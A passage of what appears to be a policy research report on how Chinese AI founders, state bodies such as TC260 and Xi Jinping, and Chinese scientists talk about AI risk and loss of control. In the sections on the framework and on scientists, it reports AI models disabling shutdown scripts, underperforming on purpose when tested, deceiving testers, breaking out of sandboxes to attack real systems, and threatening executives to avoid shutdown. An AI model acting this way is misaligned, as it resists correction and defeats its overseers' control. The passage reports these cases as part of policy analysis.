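In another exchange, an investor asks about catching up with models that appear in the garbled transcript as "Office" and "MIS". These are probably speech-recognition errors for Opus and Mythos, two Anthropic models. The Low Down takes "MIS" to be a piece of DeepSeek's own training software, which makes little sense in context. Liang considered matching the first model fairly certain and matching the second only a goal. If the second was Mythos, whose release Anthropic had restricted, Liang and his investors treated it purely as a performance target.

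The moral side of the talk concerns money. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek acted out of great goodwill towards the world, and he repeatedly spoke of "restraint" (*kezhi*, 克制), by which he meant restraint in seeking profit. He imagined AI accounting for a tenth or more of the economy, and argued that a company that wanted 5 per cent of world output would lose to one content with 1 per cent. DeepSeek therefore set its prices to recover the cost of its equipment in about ten months and gave its models away. He thought OpenAI had believed from the start that it could monopolise the world, and would keep meeting challengers as a result.

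Liang spoke fairly openly, giving figures for DeepSeek's chips that the host then asked investors not to pass on. Sinocism (2026) lists Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a state AI fund, which put in 1 billion yuan, among the investors in the round. But a founder raising money from such investors has little reason to bring up catastrophe, and none of them asked about it. The transcript therefore counts against the idea that Liang has a pressing fear that he shares whenever officials are out of the room. It can't rule out a fear that he keeps to himself or discusses only with colleagues.

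### Chen Deli at Wuzhen

DeepSeek's strongest warning came from Chen, a researcher rather than a founder. In November 2025 he appeared with five executives from other Hangzhou technology companies at the World Internet Conference, which the Chinese state organises each year in Wuzhen. The moderator, Wang Jian, asked how open-source models could help AI benefit society. Chen replied that AI would bring more opportunities in the short term but that "in the long run the risks may be bigger", according to Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript*, which calls him Victor Chen.

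He divided the future into three periods and gave technology companies a different duty in each. For the next three to five years, people and AI would enjoy a honeymoon, and companies should be "evangelists" who spread the technology cheaply. In five to ten years, AI would start replacing some jobs, and companies should act as whistleblowers, telling the public which jobs would go first and which skills would lose their value. In ten to twenty years, AI might replace most jobs and shake the social order, and companies would have to become "guardians of humanity", whose minimum task was to protect human safety. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference* translates this last role as "defenders".

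Most of the speech was about work, and news reports treated it as a forecast of unemployment. But Chen also said that the AI revolution differed from the industrial one because people were now "inventing intelligence itself". He expected that AI could become smarter than humans and an actor in society in its own right. He did not mention extinction or say that people might lose control of AI. Whether the speech counts as a frontier-risk warning depends on how much weight one gives the remark about human safety. The speech was gloomier than anything Liang has said on the record.

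Chen saw no way to stop AI development. He said some company would always push ahead, because the profit in AI comes from replacing human labour. He said he was optimistic about technology but pessimistic about society.

The other speakers said little in response to the warning. Feng Ji, whose studio made the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, said that DeepSeek had made him more optimistic because it let people around the world use advanced AI at a low price. He saw a danger that a few companies might gather the advantages of AI and push others around. Wang Jian closed by saying that people used to talk about whom AI would replace, while the panel had talked about whom it could help.

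The speech is more significant because DeepSeek had avoided conferences and the press for most of 2025. TMTPost described Chen's remarks as the company's first major public statement since January. DeepSeek reportedly needs Beijing's approval to deal with the media, so at least some people probably expected what Chen said. A DeepSeek employee could evidently tell a state forum that AI might endanger jobs, social order and human safety.

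He also gave companies the job of protecting humanity, without mentioning the party or the government. That does not fit well with the theory that Chinese technologists leave the large questions to the state. But he did not criticise any policy or ask for new rules, so the speech is weak evidence about what would happen to someone who did.

### Tang Jie's letter to his staff

Tang's letter of 11 July 2026 is the closest thing to an American founder's essay that a Chinese company has produced. Its title can be translated as "The Great Wave Has Already Arrived". According to the Korean outlet OhmyNews, the letter contains a timetable for superintelligence, which Tang thinks is near, and a plan for what to build into it.

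Tang defines AGI as the combined intelligence of all humanity, together with the ability to create knowledge as original as the theory of relativity. He expects AI to learn what "I" means, then to reach human emotions, with consciousness further off. He also uses a Google DeepMind calculation that assumes no single model ever becomes cleverer than a person. If the number of AGI copies that computers can run grew tenfold a year, there would be 100 million of them after five years. Tang argues that because these copies would freely share what they learned, together they would already amount to a superintelligence.

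TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) lists four priorities for Zhipu: tasks that take a long time, autonomous agents, models that train themselves, and "extreme safety governance".

The safety plan has two main parts. First, Tang wants to train human ethics, social norms and national law into the model as basic principles, so that the AI works for human welfare and is loyal to the country's laws. This would replace the practice of adding safeguards from outside to a finished model. Second, he wants to spend heavily on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings to learn why it makes its decisions. OhmyNews puts the sum at around 10 billion yuan, or roughly US$1.5 billion, although translations of the figure differ. It links the two parts by explaining that Zhipu can only check that the principles work if it can see inside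 the model.

A Western safety researcher would recognise much of this. Developers try to give a system the right values, and then look inside it to see whether it has them, because they fear it might behave in ways they did not intend. The loyalty to national law would be less familiar. Chinese law covers what a chatbot may say about politics, so the same technique could make an AI easier to control and its censorship harder to remove.

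OhmyNews argues that the plan goes deeper than a censorship filter, because users can retrain an open-weight model to remove a filter but not its basic principles. Tang hopes this is true, but whether trained-in values can survive determined retraining by someone who has the weights is still an open question.

In the letter, Tang also defends giving models away as a source of security. Yet Tang's example of a long task is a model that searches continuously for weaknesses in software. Three months earlier, Anthropic had restricted Mythos because it was so good at finding them, whereas Tang favored making such tools freely available.

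Tang probably aimed the letter at Beijing as well as at American laboratories. Business Standard notes that it followed a Reuters report that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced open models. Tang had built his business on open releases, so he had reason to tell his own government that openness was safe. The letter was nominally for staff, but it reached the Chinese press within a day and Bloomberg soon afterwards, while Zhipu was preparing a large share sale. It is best read as a semi-public document rather than as evidence of what Tang says in private.

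### Tang on self-improving AI

By the autumn, Tang was speaking more directly about control. On 2 November, Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang considered recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI. Tang argued that it could transform research but would also create new risks for human oversight. He has also called for international cooperation on self-improving systems.

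These remarks come closer to a warning about loss of control than anything else on record from the founder of a leading Chinese AI company. Tang said that people might no longer be able to supervise AI that improves itself. Two years earlier, Liang had discussed AGI without mentioning self-improvement or the loss of supervision. Tang's remarks are still mild compared with Musk's or Amodei's. He did not mention extinction, give a probability of disaster or suggest that anyone should slow down.

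Zhipu is building the kind of system its founder described. CNA reports that on 13 September the company said it would spend about 60 per cent of the proceeds of a US$5 billion fundraising on its next models and a "fully self-training system". Researchers at MiniMax had already published "Early Echoes of Self-Evolution", an article about a model that updates its memory and builds new skills while running training experiments. Tang is in much the same position as the American founders who warn about a technology while racing to build it, so people who accuse them of hypocrisy could fairly accuse him too.

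### Which dangers, and for which audience

| Speaker and date | Audience | Danger named | Answer offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, May 2023 | Chinese business press | a few companies monopolising AI | open, cheap models |
| Liang, July 2024 | Chinese business press | none from AI itself | none |
| Chen, November 2025 | state forum | job loss, social upheaval, threats to human safety | companies warn the public, then protect it |
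| Liang, about May 2026 | investors | one company taking too large a share | restraint over profit, open models |
| Tang, July 2026 | staff, then the press | a few controlling AI; AI without sound values | openness, built-in values, interpretability |
| Tang, autumn 2026 | general public | self-improving AI that people cannot oversee | international cooperation |

The danger raised most often, including by Liang, Tang and Feng, is that a few companies will own the technology. Some Western executives raise it too. Parekh finds that Zuckerberg also names concentrated power as the main risk, and Mensch of Mistral now says much the same. All of these executives except Feng run companies that have released open models, so the concern is linked to business model at least as closely as to nationality. The danger is real, but these companies' own products are also the remedy for it.

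Among these statements, the clearest warnings came at a state forum and in Tang's public remarks, while the closed meeting with investors contained none. This is surprising, because someone who feared punishment would presumably speak more freely in private than at a state event. With so few speakers, the pattern could be due to chance or to a difference in temperament between Liang and the other two. But the public warnings at least make it hard to argue that people in the industry are forbidden to mention serious AI risk at all.

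Chinese businesspeople have mostly either dismissed AI risk to foreign journalists, as Ray Von of OpenPie did, or said nothing about it. But Xu Zhijun of Huawei told reporters that Chinese AI may not yet be capable of catastrophe, which leaves open that it could be later.

Liang talks about AI making up a large share of the world economy, and Tang writes about machine consciousness. This counts against the idea that they leave large questions about civilisation to the Communist Party. Their statements fit better with sincere optimism, or with a calculation that promises are safer and more profitable than warnings.

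### What has changed since 2025

In 2023 and 2024, the best-known statements by a Chinese AI founder were about curiosity, open research and catching up. Since then, Chen has said that companies may one day have to protect human safety. Tang, who had earlier made safety one of four research priorities, has said that self-improving AI could weaken human oversight. The Future of Life Institute's index shows the same shift at Zhipu.

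The change is uneven, though. Chen's speech presented the replacement of most human work as a threat to society. Liang's talk to investors half a year later gave no such warning. Liang said that an AI able to learn on the job could take over people's work, and treated this as a milestone. The leaders who have given warnings have not called for restraint in development either. Chen thought that slowing down was impossible, and Tang asked for cooperation while raising money to go faster.

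Tang's shift roughly fits the idea that Chinese developers warn more as their models become more capable. Zhipu now measures its models against Anthropic's and budgets for self-training. But Tang also became much more prominent in 2026, after Zhipu listed in Hong Kong and its share price rose about thirteenfold in six months. Some of the apparent change may come from journalists paying closer attention to him.

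### Gaps in the record

Chinese founders tend to avoid the media, as a commentator quoted in OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng breaks his silence* points out, and they rarely get the chance to explain their ideas at length. Readers have to infer Liang's views on risk from two interviews and one unconfirmed transcript, and nobody asked him in any of them whether AI was dangerous.

Many Chinese executives speak at domestic events, so what readers abroad see also depends on what gets transcribed and translated. The transcript of the January 2026 talks in Beijing by Tang, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and others came from an influencer's account called Cyber Zen Heart, and ChinaTalk published it in English. Foreign newsletters choose material that interests their subscribers, who mostly want to know about chips, business models and competition with America, so a few sentences about safety in a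 long Chinese speech could easily go unnoticed.

Liang, Chen and Tang speak for only two companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu, both unusually committed to AGI. In their best-documented statements, these companies' leaders have talked far more about building and sharing AGI than about surviving it. Eddie Wu of Alibaba, Yan Junjie of MiniMax, Robin Li of the search company Baidu and Zhou Hongyi of the security company 360 have different customers and different things to lose, so their opinions can't be inferred from Liang's. The record therefore doesn't show that Chinese founders as a group see no danger.

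## What Chinese officials and state documents have said

Chinese officials wrote about AI escaping human control two years before Tang Jie spoke of AI that people might be unable to oversee. In September 2024, a cybersecurity standards committee listed it last among the risks in a document. By September 2026, it appeared in the preface and governing principles of that document, and Xi Jinping, China's leader, had raised it in a public speech.

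### Control over content came first

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. It was mostly an industrial plan, meant to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The planners expected AI to disrupt employment, privacy, law and ethics, and wanted its development to be "safe, reliable and controllable", a phrase officials still use.

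China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI are its main binding rules for chatbots. They mostly govern what a public service may produce and what data its developer may use, and they require providers to uphold "core socialist values". According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished the rules, then released several major products once the rules took effect in August 2023. Beijing can evidently delay a product it isn't ready for, although its main worry in this case was content.

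The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued the national standard on testing chatbots, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). In a note on the standard, CSET's translators doubted that regulators could enforce its stricter measures when competition was so fierce and new models came out so quickly.

Chinese diplomats warned foreign audiences about a different danger, runaway AI, before it entered China's domestic guidance. In July 2023, the month in which the CAC published the generative AI rules, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people should be able to press a stop button at critical moments. The speech appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by the Machine Intelligence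 Research Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence.

### One framework in three versions

That guidance is the AI Safety Governance Framework. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes many of China's technical standards for AI, has issued a version each September since 2024, during the country's cybersecurity week. The CAC directs the work, and research institutes and companies help draft the framework, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

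The framework is not law. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare it to the US standards agency's voluntary risk framework, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second version, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks.

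The passages on loss of control changed a good deal between versions.

| | September 2024 | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the text | last risk on the list, under "ethical risks" | a "derivative" risk, and a new principle | preface, principles, and several classes of risk |
| What AI might do | gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power, try to seize control | the same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | deceive testers, hide its abilities, refuse instructions, attack outside systems, improve itself |
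| When | in the future | in the future | some cases already reported |
| Principle | none on loss of control | "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" | the same, with AI agents named as a leading risk |
| Remedies offered | filtering data and checking outputs, for ethical risks generally | human control at critical stages, circuit breakers | laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response |

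TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) covers the scenario of an AI system trying to seize control in a single sentence, after entries on social prejudice and on changing views of employment and childbirth. A reader could easily take it for an afterthought, particularly as the proposed safeguard of filtering training data would do little against such a system.

The 2025 version kept most of the earlier sentence and added a possible trigger, sudden "leaps" in AI's intelligence beyond what anyone expected (quoted in Jiang (2025), *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). Regulators can't count on seeing a sudden leap coming in time to write rules, so TC260 recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and wanted people to keep the final decision at critical stages. It also introduced five grades of risk, the highest being "extremely serious",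 according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more concrete. Its preface describes AI that learns, optimises and recursively improves itself, and calls for vigilance about whether its speed and direction will exceed human prediction and control. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) summarises this as a warning that AI "may show" a self-accelerating trend, but the Chinese is firmer and can be translated as "has already shown".

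The document also treats some dangers previously placed in the distant future as faults of present models. Its list of "inherent" risks includes models that break rules to finish a task, take permissions nobody gave them, or deceive the people testing them. A boxed note recounts industry reports of a model that disabled a shutdown script so it could keep working, and of others that deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested. It also mentions models that broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores. The note names no company, but the last case closely resembles the July 2026 attack by OpenAI models on Hugging Face.

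The 2024 principles promised timely action on threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. By 2026 the corresponding list also included threats to human survival and development, and TC260 wanted research into common rules for "catastrophic risks" (*zainanxing fengxian*, 灾难性风险).

Every revision continued to promote AI. TC260 called innovative development a priority in 2024 and the "first priority" in 2026. In the 2026 version, it also promised developers room to make and correct mistakes in regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new products under supervision.

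Loss of control is also just one of many risks listed in these documents. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in the 2025 version and expected political content to remain the party's first concern. OhmyNews found that the 2026 list covers the dangers American lawmakers discuss, along with threats to state ideology, "cognitive warfare", damage to cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions.

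The 2025 version lists Alibaba and Huawei in its acknowledgements. This doesn't show who wrote which passage. But some people in the Chinese industry evidently helped with a state document about AI competing with humanity for control, while their chief executives said little on the subject.

### What Xi has said

Xi made his best-known early remarks on AI risk in April 2025, at a study session of the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body. He told its members that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks the country had never faced. He called for better laws and ethical rules, and for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". The published summary of his remarks does not describe AI escaping human control.

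He came closer in January 2026, at another Politburo study session, this one on future technologies in general. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that he warned about loss of control at that session, though not specifically about AI.

On 17 July 2026, Xi gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first in-person appearance there. He asked how people should get along with "thinking machines". In the English version that MIRI quotes, he said that with AI advancing so fast, governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He wanted AI to be "always under human control". Arcesati says the speech was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk of AI in particular.

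Xi could have said the same thing to colleagues earlier, since the party publishes only summaries of Politburo study sessions. The audience certainly changed in July, when he said it to the whole country and to foreign guests.

The prominence Xi gave safety also mattered. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, observes in DigiChina's collection that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech or mention it out of duty. Xi had already given AI safety more attention than usual at a national science conference a few days earlier. But he also renewed China's commitment to open-source AI, which shows that he did not consider the danger a reason to stop releasing models openly. MIRI, which was looking for signs that China would cooperate on safety, did not mention the open-source commitment.

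### What "control" means

Nobody outside the leadership knows exactly what Xi wants people to keep control of. Arcesati says that "controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) has appeared in Chinese AI policy for years with several meanings. It can refer to the party's political control, to protection against hackers, or to a preference for Chinese technology over foreign technology that a rival could cut off. The phrase "loss of control" is newer, and she thinks it probably refers to AI systems that misbehave. She isn't convinced that Chinese leaders worry about alignment as the international safety community understands it.

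Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing. The glossary distinguishes between a machine failing to follow set rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to manage it. A badly built factory robot could meet the first description without threatening civilisation.

Arcesati finds one hint of concern about alignment in Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (*neisheng he yansheng fengxian*, 内生和衍生风险), since an inherent risk might be a flaw in a model's design. This is probably weak evidence, because Xi's speechwriters may have borrowed the terms from TC260's framework, which uses "inherent" and "secondary" (or "derivative") as names for two classes of risk. The inherent class includes deceptive models, but also mislabelled data and interruptions in the supply of chips.

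She also mentions an essay that the party's main theory journal published the day before the speech. It leaned towards a broader idea of human control, in which people must keep their judgement and sense of agency as machines take over more of their thinking. A society could lose this kind of control even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked.

The political reading has good support in China's binding rules. Alex Colville of the China Media Project asked three approved Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two gave only a stock reply about the government's work for ethnic minorities, and the third recommended some programmes but praised the government's own. All three came from companies that had signed the December 2024 pledge on AI *anquan* or helped draft the chatbot standard.

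Political control explains the rules for chatbots well enough, but not all of the 2026 framework. The framework also covers models disabling their own shutdown scripts, which a censor has no particular reason to care about. TC260 writes that inadequate alignment in training can leave a model without properly absorbed safety rules. Here, officials and their advisers are clearly describing a problem that a Western alignment researcher would recognise.

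Two Chinese specialists went further in commentaries on the 2025 version of the framework. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology described the new principle as a guard against runaway risks to human survival.

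Chinese officials may not see much conflict between these meanings. Sheehan and Singer say the party fears AI escaping human control, and "therefore the party's". A system that ignores its operators would also ignore the state, so an official can worry about both without deciding which is worse. Xi's speech is compatible with every meaning. The technical text most strongly supports alignment and cybersecurity, and the chatbot rules support political control.

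### Rules for agents and targets for adoption

In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning commission and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and software weaknesses. According to CNA, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and reversing an agent's improper actions, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The word "operational" suggests errors such as deleting the wrong files more than an agent deliberately acting against its developers, but the same safeguards would help with both.

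TC260 added an appendix on agents to its framework in September. According to OhmyNews, the appendix recommends that every agent have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, that a person approve its riskier actions, and that operators cancel its credentials when they retire it. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told CNA that it would be the first in the world.

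On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, asked for particular vigilance about frontier models that get out of their test environments and attack real systems. One Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had already bypassed a sandbox in August while the British AI Security Institute was testing it.

Chinese officials wrote these precautions while trying to get AI agents, which are among the products the CAC is most worried about, into as much of the economy as possible. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications of above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. It also has a short passage on safety, mainly about opaque models, hallucination and discrimination.

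Chinese officials see no contradiction between promoting AI and making it safe. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, opened a January 2026 report with the AI Plus initiative and argued that the "flywheel" of development needs a "safety core" inside it. According to the Chinese-language Global Times, the engineer Wu Jiangxing told security specialists at a conference that month that countries would win in AI by using it on a large scale. He said this required the public to dare to use it, industries such as power and finance to dare to spread it, and regulators to dare to manage it. In this way of thinking, safety makes wider use possible and is rarely a reason to build less capable systems.

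### How a phrase travels

State messaging, the themes and wording a government sets for others to repeat, often starts with a leader. Xi proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and stressed that AI should become safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. TC260 wrote at the start of its 2024 framework that it was carrying out that initiative. The state research institute quoted the same four qualities in the preface of its December 2024 report on AI risk, then discussed what companies should do about that risk.

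Language from Xi's July 2026 speech entered official documents even faster. He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and keep AI under human control, and two months later TC260's framework included that call almost word for word as a principle. Part of the call repeated what he had told the Politburo in 2025. The day after the framework came out, a foreign ministry spokesman used Xi's phrase about inherent and secondary risks, ETV Bharat reported.

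The media then explain the text to the public. State television interviewed specialists from bodies linked to the CAC for CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report that opens with the equal weight China gives to development and safety. One of them, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre, acknowledged that China urgently needed regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails. Within two days, China Daily ran a commentary headlined *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

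Companies come last and have more freedom in what they repeat. At the Shanghai conference, Samm Sacks of New America, a US think tank, saw officials and academics use careful language to signal broad aims, which companies would then interpret and might profit from following. A company can quote such language when it applies for approval, seeks state investment or deals with a regulator.

Ideas about AI risk also pass from specialists up to leaders. TC260 wrote about AI seizing control nearly two years before Xi is known to have mentioned the danger, and it named the classes of inherent and derivative risk before he used the terms. Specialists seem to have tried out the vocabulary in a non-binding document before Xi gave it his authority. Someone who studied only speeches would therefore date the official concern too late.

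Once a leader has used a phrase, others can use it with less risk. A Chinese founder who warned in late 2026 that people must prevent loss of control would have been repeating the head of state. The press had reported Tang Jie's remarks on self-improving AI by early November, some weeks after TC260 expressed the same worry in its preface, though that may be a coincidence. Tang can't have taken the safety plan in his July letter from Xi's speech, because the letter came out six days earlier.

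Official statements also shape the discussion by describing AI as a danger that the state can manage with standards, tests and international cooperation. This makes it hard to suggest that the government itself is moving too fast. Anyone who describes AI differently has to guess how officials will react.

State media sometimes publish views that depart from the official line. In February 2026 China Daily published *Superintelligence development* (2026), extracts from an interview in which a commentator from the party's People's Daily and the scientist Zeng Yi discussed superintelligence that might turn out to be malevolent. Zeng thought it better to slow down a little than to risk an irreversible disaster. The editors noted that the views weren't necessarily theirs, and Zeng also praised China's governance initiatives. He criticised a worldwide race without blaming any Chinese policy, which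 probably made the interview easier to print.

Founders can therefore safely repeat official statements about AI risk, but most have rarely done so. At least since the summer of 2026, fear of mentioning the subject can't be the whole reason. They may still fear going beyond the approved wording by estimating the chance of extinction or asking for a halt.

### What official warnings are used for

Within China, the warnings are a step toward rules. Sheehan and Singer think the framework's main readers are Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* adds that the CAC became cautious about new binding law after the 2023 rules and used the yearly framework to keep its influence. That caution may be easing. Sun Xiaobo, a foreign ministry official, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China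 was speeding up research on a broader AI law, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

Abroad, the warnings support China's claim to a leading role in global governance. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. He recommended rules under the United Nations. That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international body for AI.

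China established the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026. In DigiChina's collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes it as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese AI. She thinks it may attract governments that can't afford the best American models and had no say in earlier institutions. But China's previous attempts to found technology bodies have had little success, and Schaefer wants to see a wider range of members before she is convinced. TC260's principles already describe the organisation as an authoritative and open platform.

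Official statements about AI risk also serve as criticism of the United States. TC260 lists foreign export controls among AI's inherent safety risks because they could cut off the supply of chips, software and tools. The first version had an almost identical clause, though OhmyNews considers this one the most notable in the 2026 version. The later text adds services to the things a foreign government might cut off. According to OhmyNews, an appendix lists respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides among the principles of trustworthy AI.

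The Chinese drafters classify American chip export controls as an AI safety risk, which American officials would not do. The classification makes sense to the drafters because *anquan* covers a country's dependence on a hostile supplier as well as the behaviour of a model. It also lets Chinese diplomats complain about export controls while discussing AI safety.

### Concern or positioning

Official language on loss of control has become stronger since 2024, and Chinese models have come closer to the American ones over the same period. Lu writes that while Chinese models lagged, decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant matter and regulated applications instead. In her account, Beijing took up the subject as the models approached the frontier, partly because a country that wants to lead has to address what other countries worry about. She leaves open whether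 the change is strategic or opportunistic.

The timing fits her account only roughly. TC260 first described AI seizing control in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese models famous. Specialists were therefore concerned before Chinese models caught up, though the subject became more prominent as they did. The incidents that made the 2026 text concrete seem to have happened mostly in American models, and they would have given Chinese officials reason to worry however advanced China's own industry was.

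Sheehan and Singer found several signs that the framework is more than a display for foreigners. TC260 published the 2025 version at a domestic event, a week before the UN General Assembly, where China promoted a different initiative about spreading AI. Earlier versions had also led to standards. Some evidence points the other way, since TC260 provides an official English translation of each version, and Chinese diplomats spoke of runaway AI a year before it appeared in any of them.

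All three versions came out in the second or third week of September. It would therefore be a mistake to read much into the 2026 version coming out in the middle of the American argument over a slowdown and shortly before Xi was due in Washington.

Both motives are probably present, in different people. The drafters who describe a model hiding its abilities from testers seem worried about that, while a diplomat who quotes them to a developing country may mostly want its government to join the new organisation. Xi could have either motive, or both.

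Rules that hold back Chinese developers would be better evidence of concern about AI risk than official statements. Lu notes that China still places only modest requirements on foundation models. Sheehan and Singer's earlier judgement that Beijing gives development more weight than risk, in rhetoric and in practice, still described policy well in early 2026. Arcesati can't tell whether the limits Beijing was reportedly considering on foreign access to open models reflect a fear of misaligned AI or of losing valuable know-how. Schaefer expects stricter capability tests before models are released and tighter rules on what companies may release. Those changes would delay Chinese developers and might prevent them from releasing some open models.

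## What scientists in China and the West have said

In July 2024, Andrew Yao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a new species far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing. His warning was much blunter than Xi Jinping's remarks about loss of control at the same conference two years later. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, quote Yao's speech and trace worries about catastrophic AI risk among Chinese technical experts back to at least the late 2010s.

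The best-known Western scientists who talk this way are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both Turing Award winners working in Canada. Yao's language is at least as strong as theirs, and he sometimes uses the same evidence. In June 2025 he cited a model that had sent threatening emails to company executives to avoid being shut down. In February 2026 Bengio said that early signs of deception and cheating had made several theoretical worries practical, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. The wide gap between American and Chinese founders is mostly absent among prominent scientists.

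### Seven Chinese voices

Most Chinese scientists who discuss extreme risk work at universities or state-backed laboratories. Several have also advised the government or worked in industry.

| Scientist | Main post | Ties to government or industry |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | dean of Tsinghua's College of AI | Xi praised his work in a public letter; his students have gone on to leading AI start-ups |
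| Zhang Ya-Qin | dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research | former president of Baidu |
| Zeng Yi | professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | runs Beijing's municipal AI safety institute; sits on a national AI governance committee |
| Huang Tiejun | professor at Peking University | chairs the state-backed Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) |
| Zhou Bowen | director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory | the laboratory is state-backed; he once led AI at the online retailer JD.com |
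| Zhang Bo | professor at Tsinghua, a founder of the field in China | chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products |
| Xue Lan | dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College | a policy scholar who advises the State Council |

Huang has one of the longest records of discussing AI risk. In 2015 he wrote that nothing fundamental prevented a machine "superbrain" from surpassing people, and that it might be an angel or a devil. In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on the risks of AGI. They worried that people can't interpret models, that algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and that nobody could control a machine's "consciousness", by which they seem to have meant something like scheming. Logogram finds that the paper resembles Western work in outline but is often confused in its details.

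Huang has consistently expected AGI around 2045. He began to discuss the danger when he thought AGI was thirty years away, so believing that dangerous AI is distant doesn't necessarily keep someone quiet. By 2025 he preferred building defences to slowing development, and said that people should make stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. According to Logogram, however, BAAI has produced little safety research.

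Zeng's argument is partly moral. He told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and that people had not yet given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them. He thinks such a system might see humans as humans see ants, and that people who treat other living things badly can't expect better treatment themselves. MIRI also quotes him as saying, on an April 2026 panel with US senator Bernie Sanders, that there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough.

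In 2023, Zhang Ya-Qin, who used to run one of China's largest internet companies, compared AI to nuclear technology. He said it might have been best if humanity had never discovered uranium and radium.

At the Wuzhen conference in 2022, Zhang Bo said people had expected to lose control of robots only when they became about as clever as humans, but had already lost control of quite rudimentary ones. He was talking about how hard it is to control neural networks. At the time he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to make weapons, and worried more about deepfake fraud. He has also said that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and that such machines need restrictions. His post at RealAI gives him some commercial reason to stress these problems.

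Zhou talks less about catastrophe and more about balancing safety with capability. His "AI-45° Law" holds that the two should improve at the same rate, which would form a 45-degree line on a graph. Logogram credits his laboratory with much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Logogram is less impressed by SafeWork-R1, which Zhou presents as safe by design, because the model's training looks much like that of other reasoning models.

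Xue has worked mainly through policy. He chaired an advisory body to the science ministry whose 2021 ethical norms called for AI to always be kept under human control. Xi used almost the same words five years later. In 2024 Xue, Yao, Bengio and others published an article in the journal *Science* warning of an "irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Xue also sat on the Sanders panel, where he complained that international agreements on AI were fragmented. The Institute for AI International Governance, which he heads, reported that the four speakers on the panel, two Chinese and two Western, agreed that uncontrollable AI was plausible and not distant science fiction.

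### Who signed the open letters

Scientists supplied nearly all the known Chinese signatures on four international statements.

| Statement | What it asked for | Chinese academics who signed | Heads of Chinese AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4 | at least 2: Huang, Zeng | none known |
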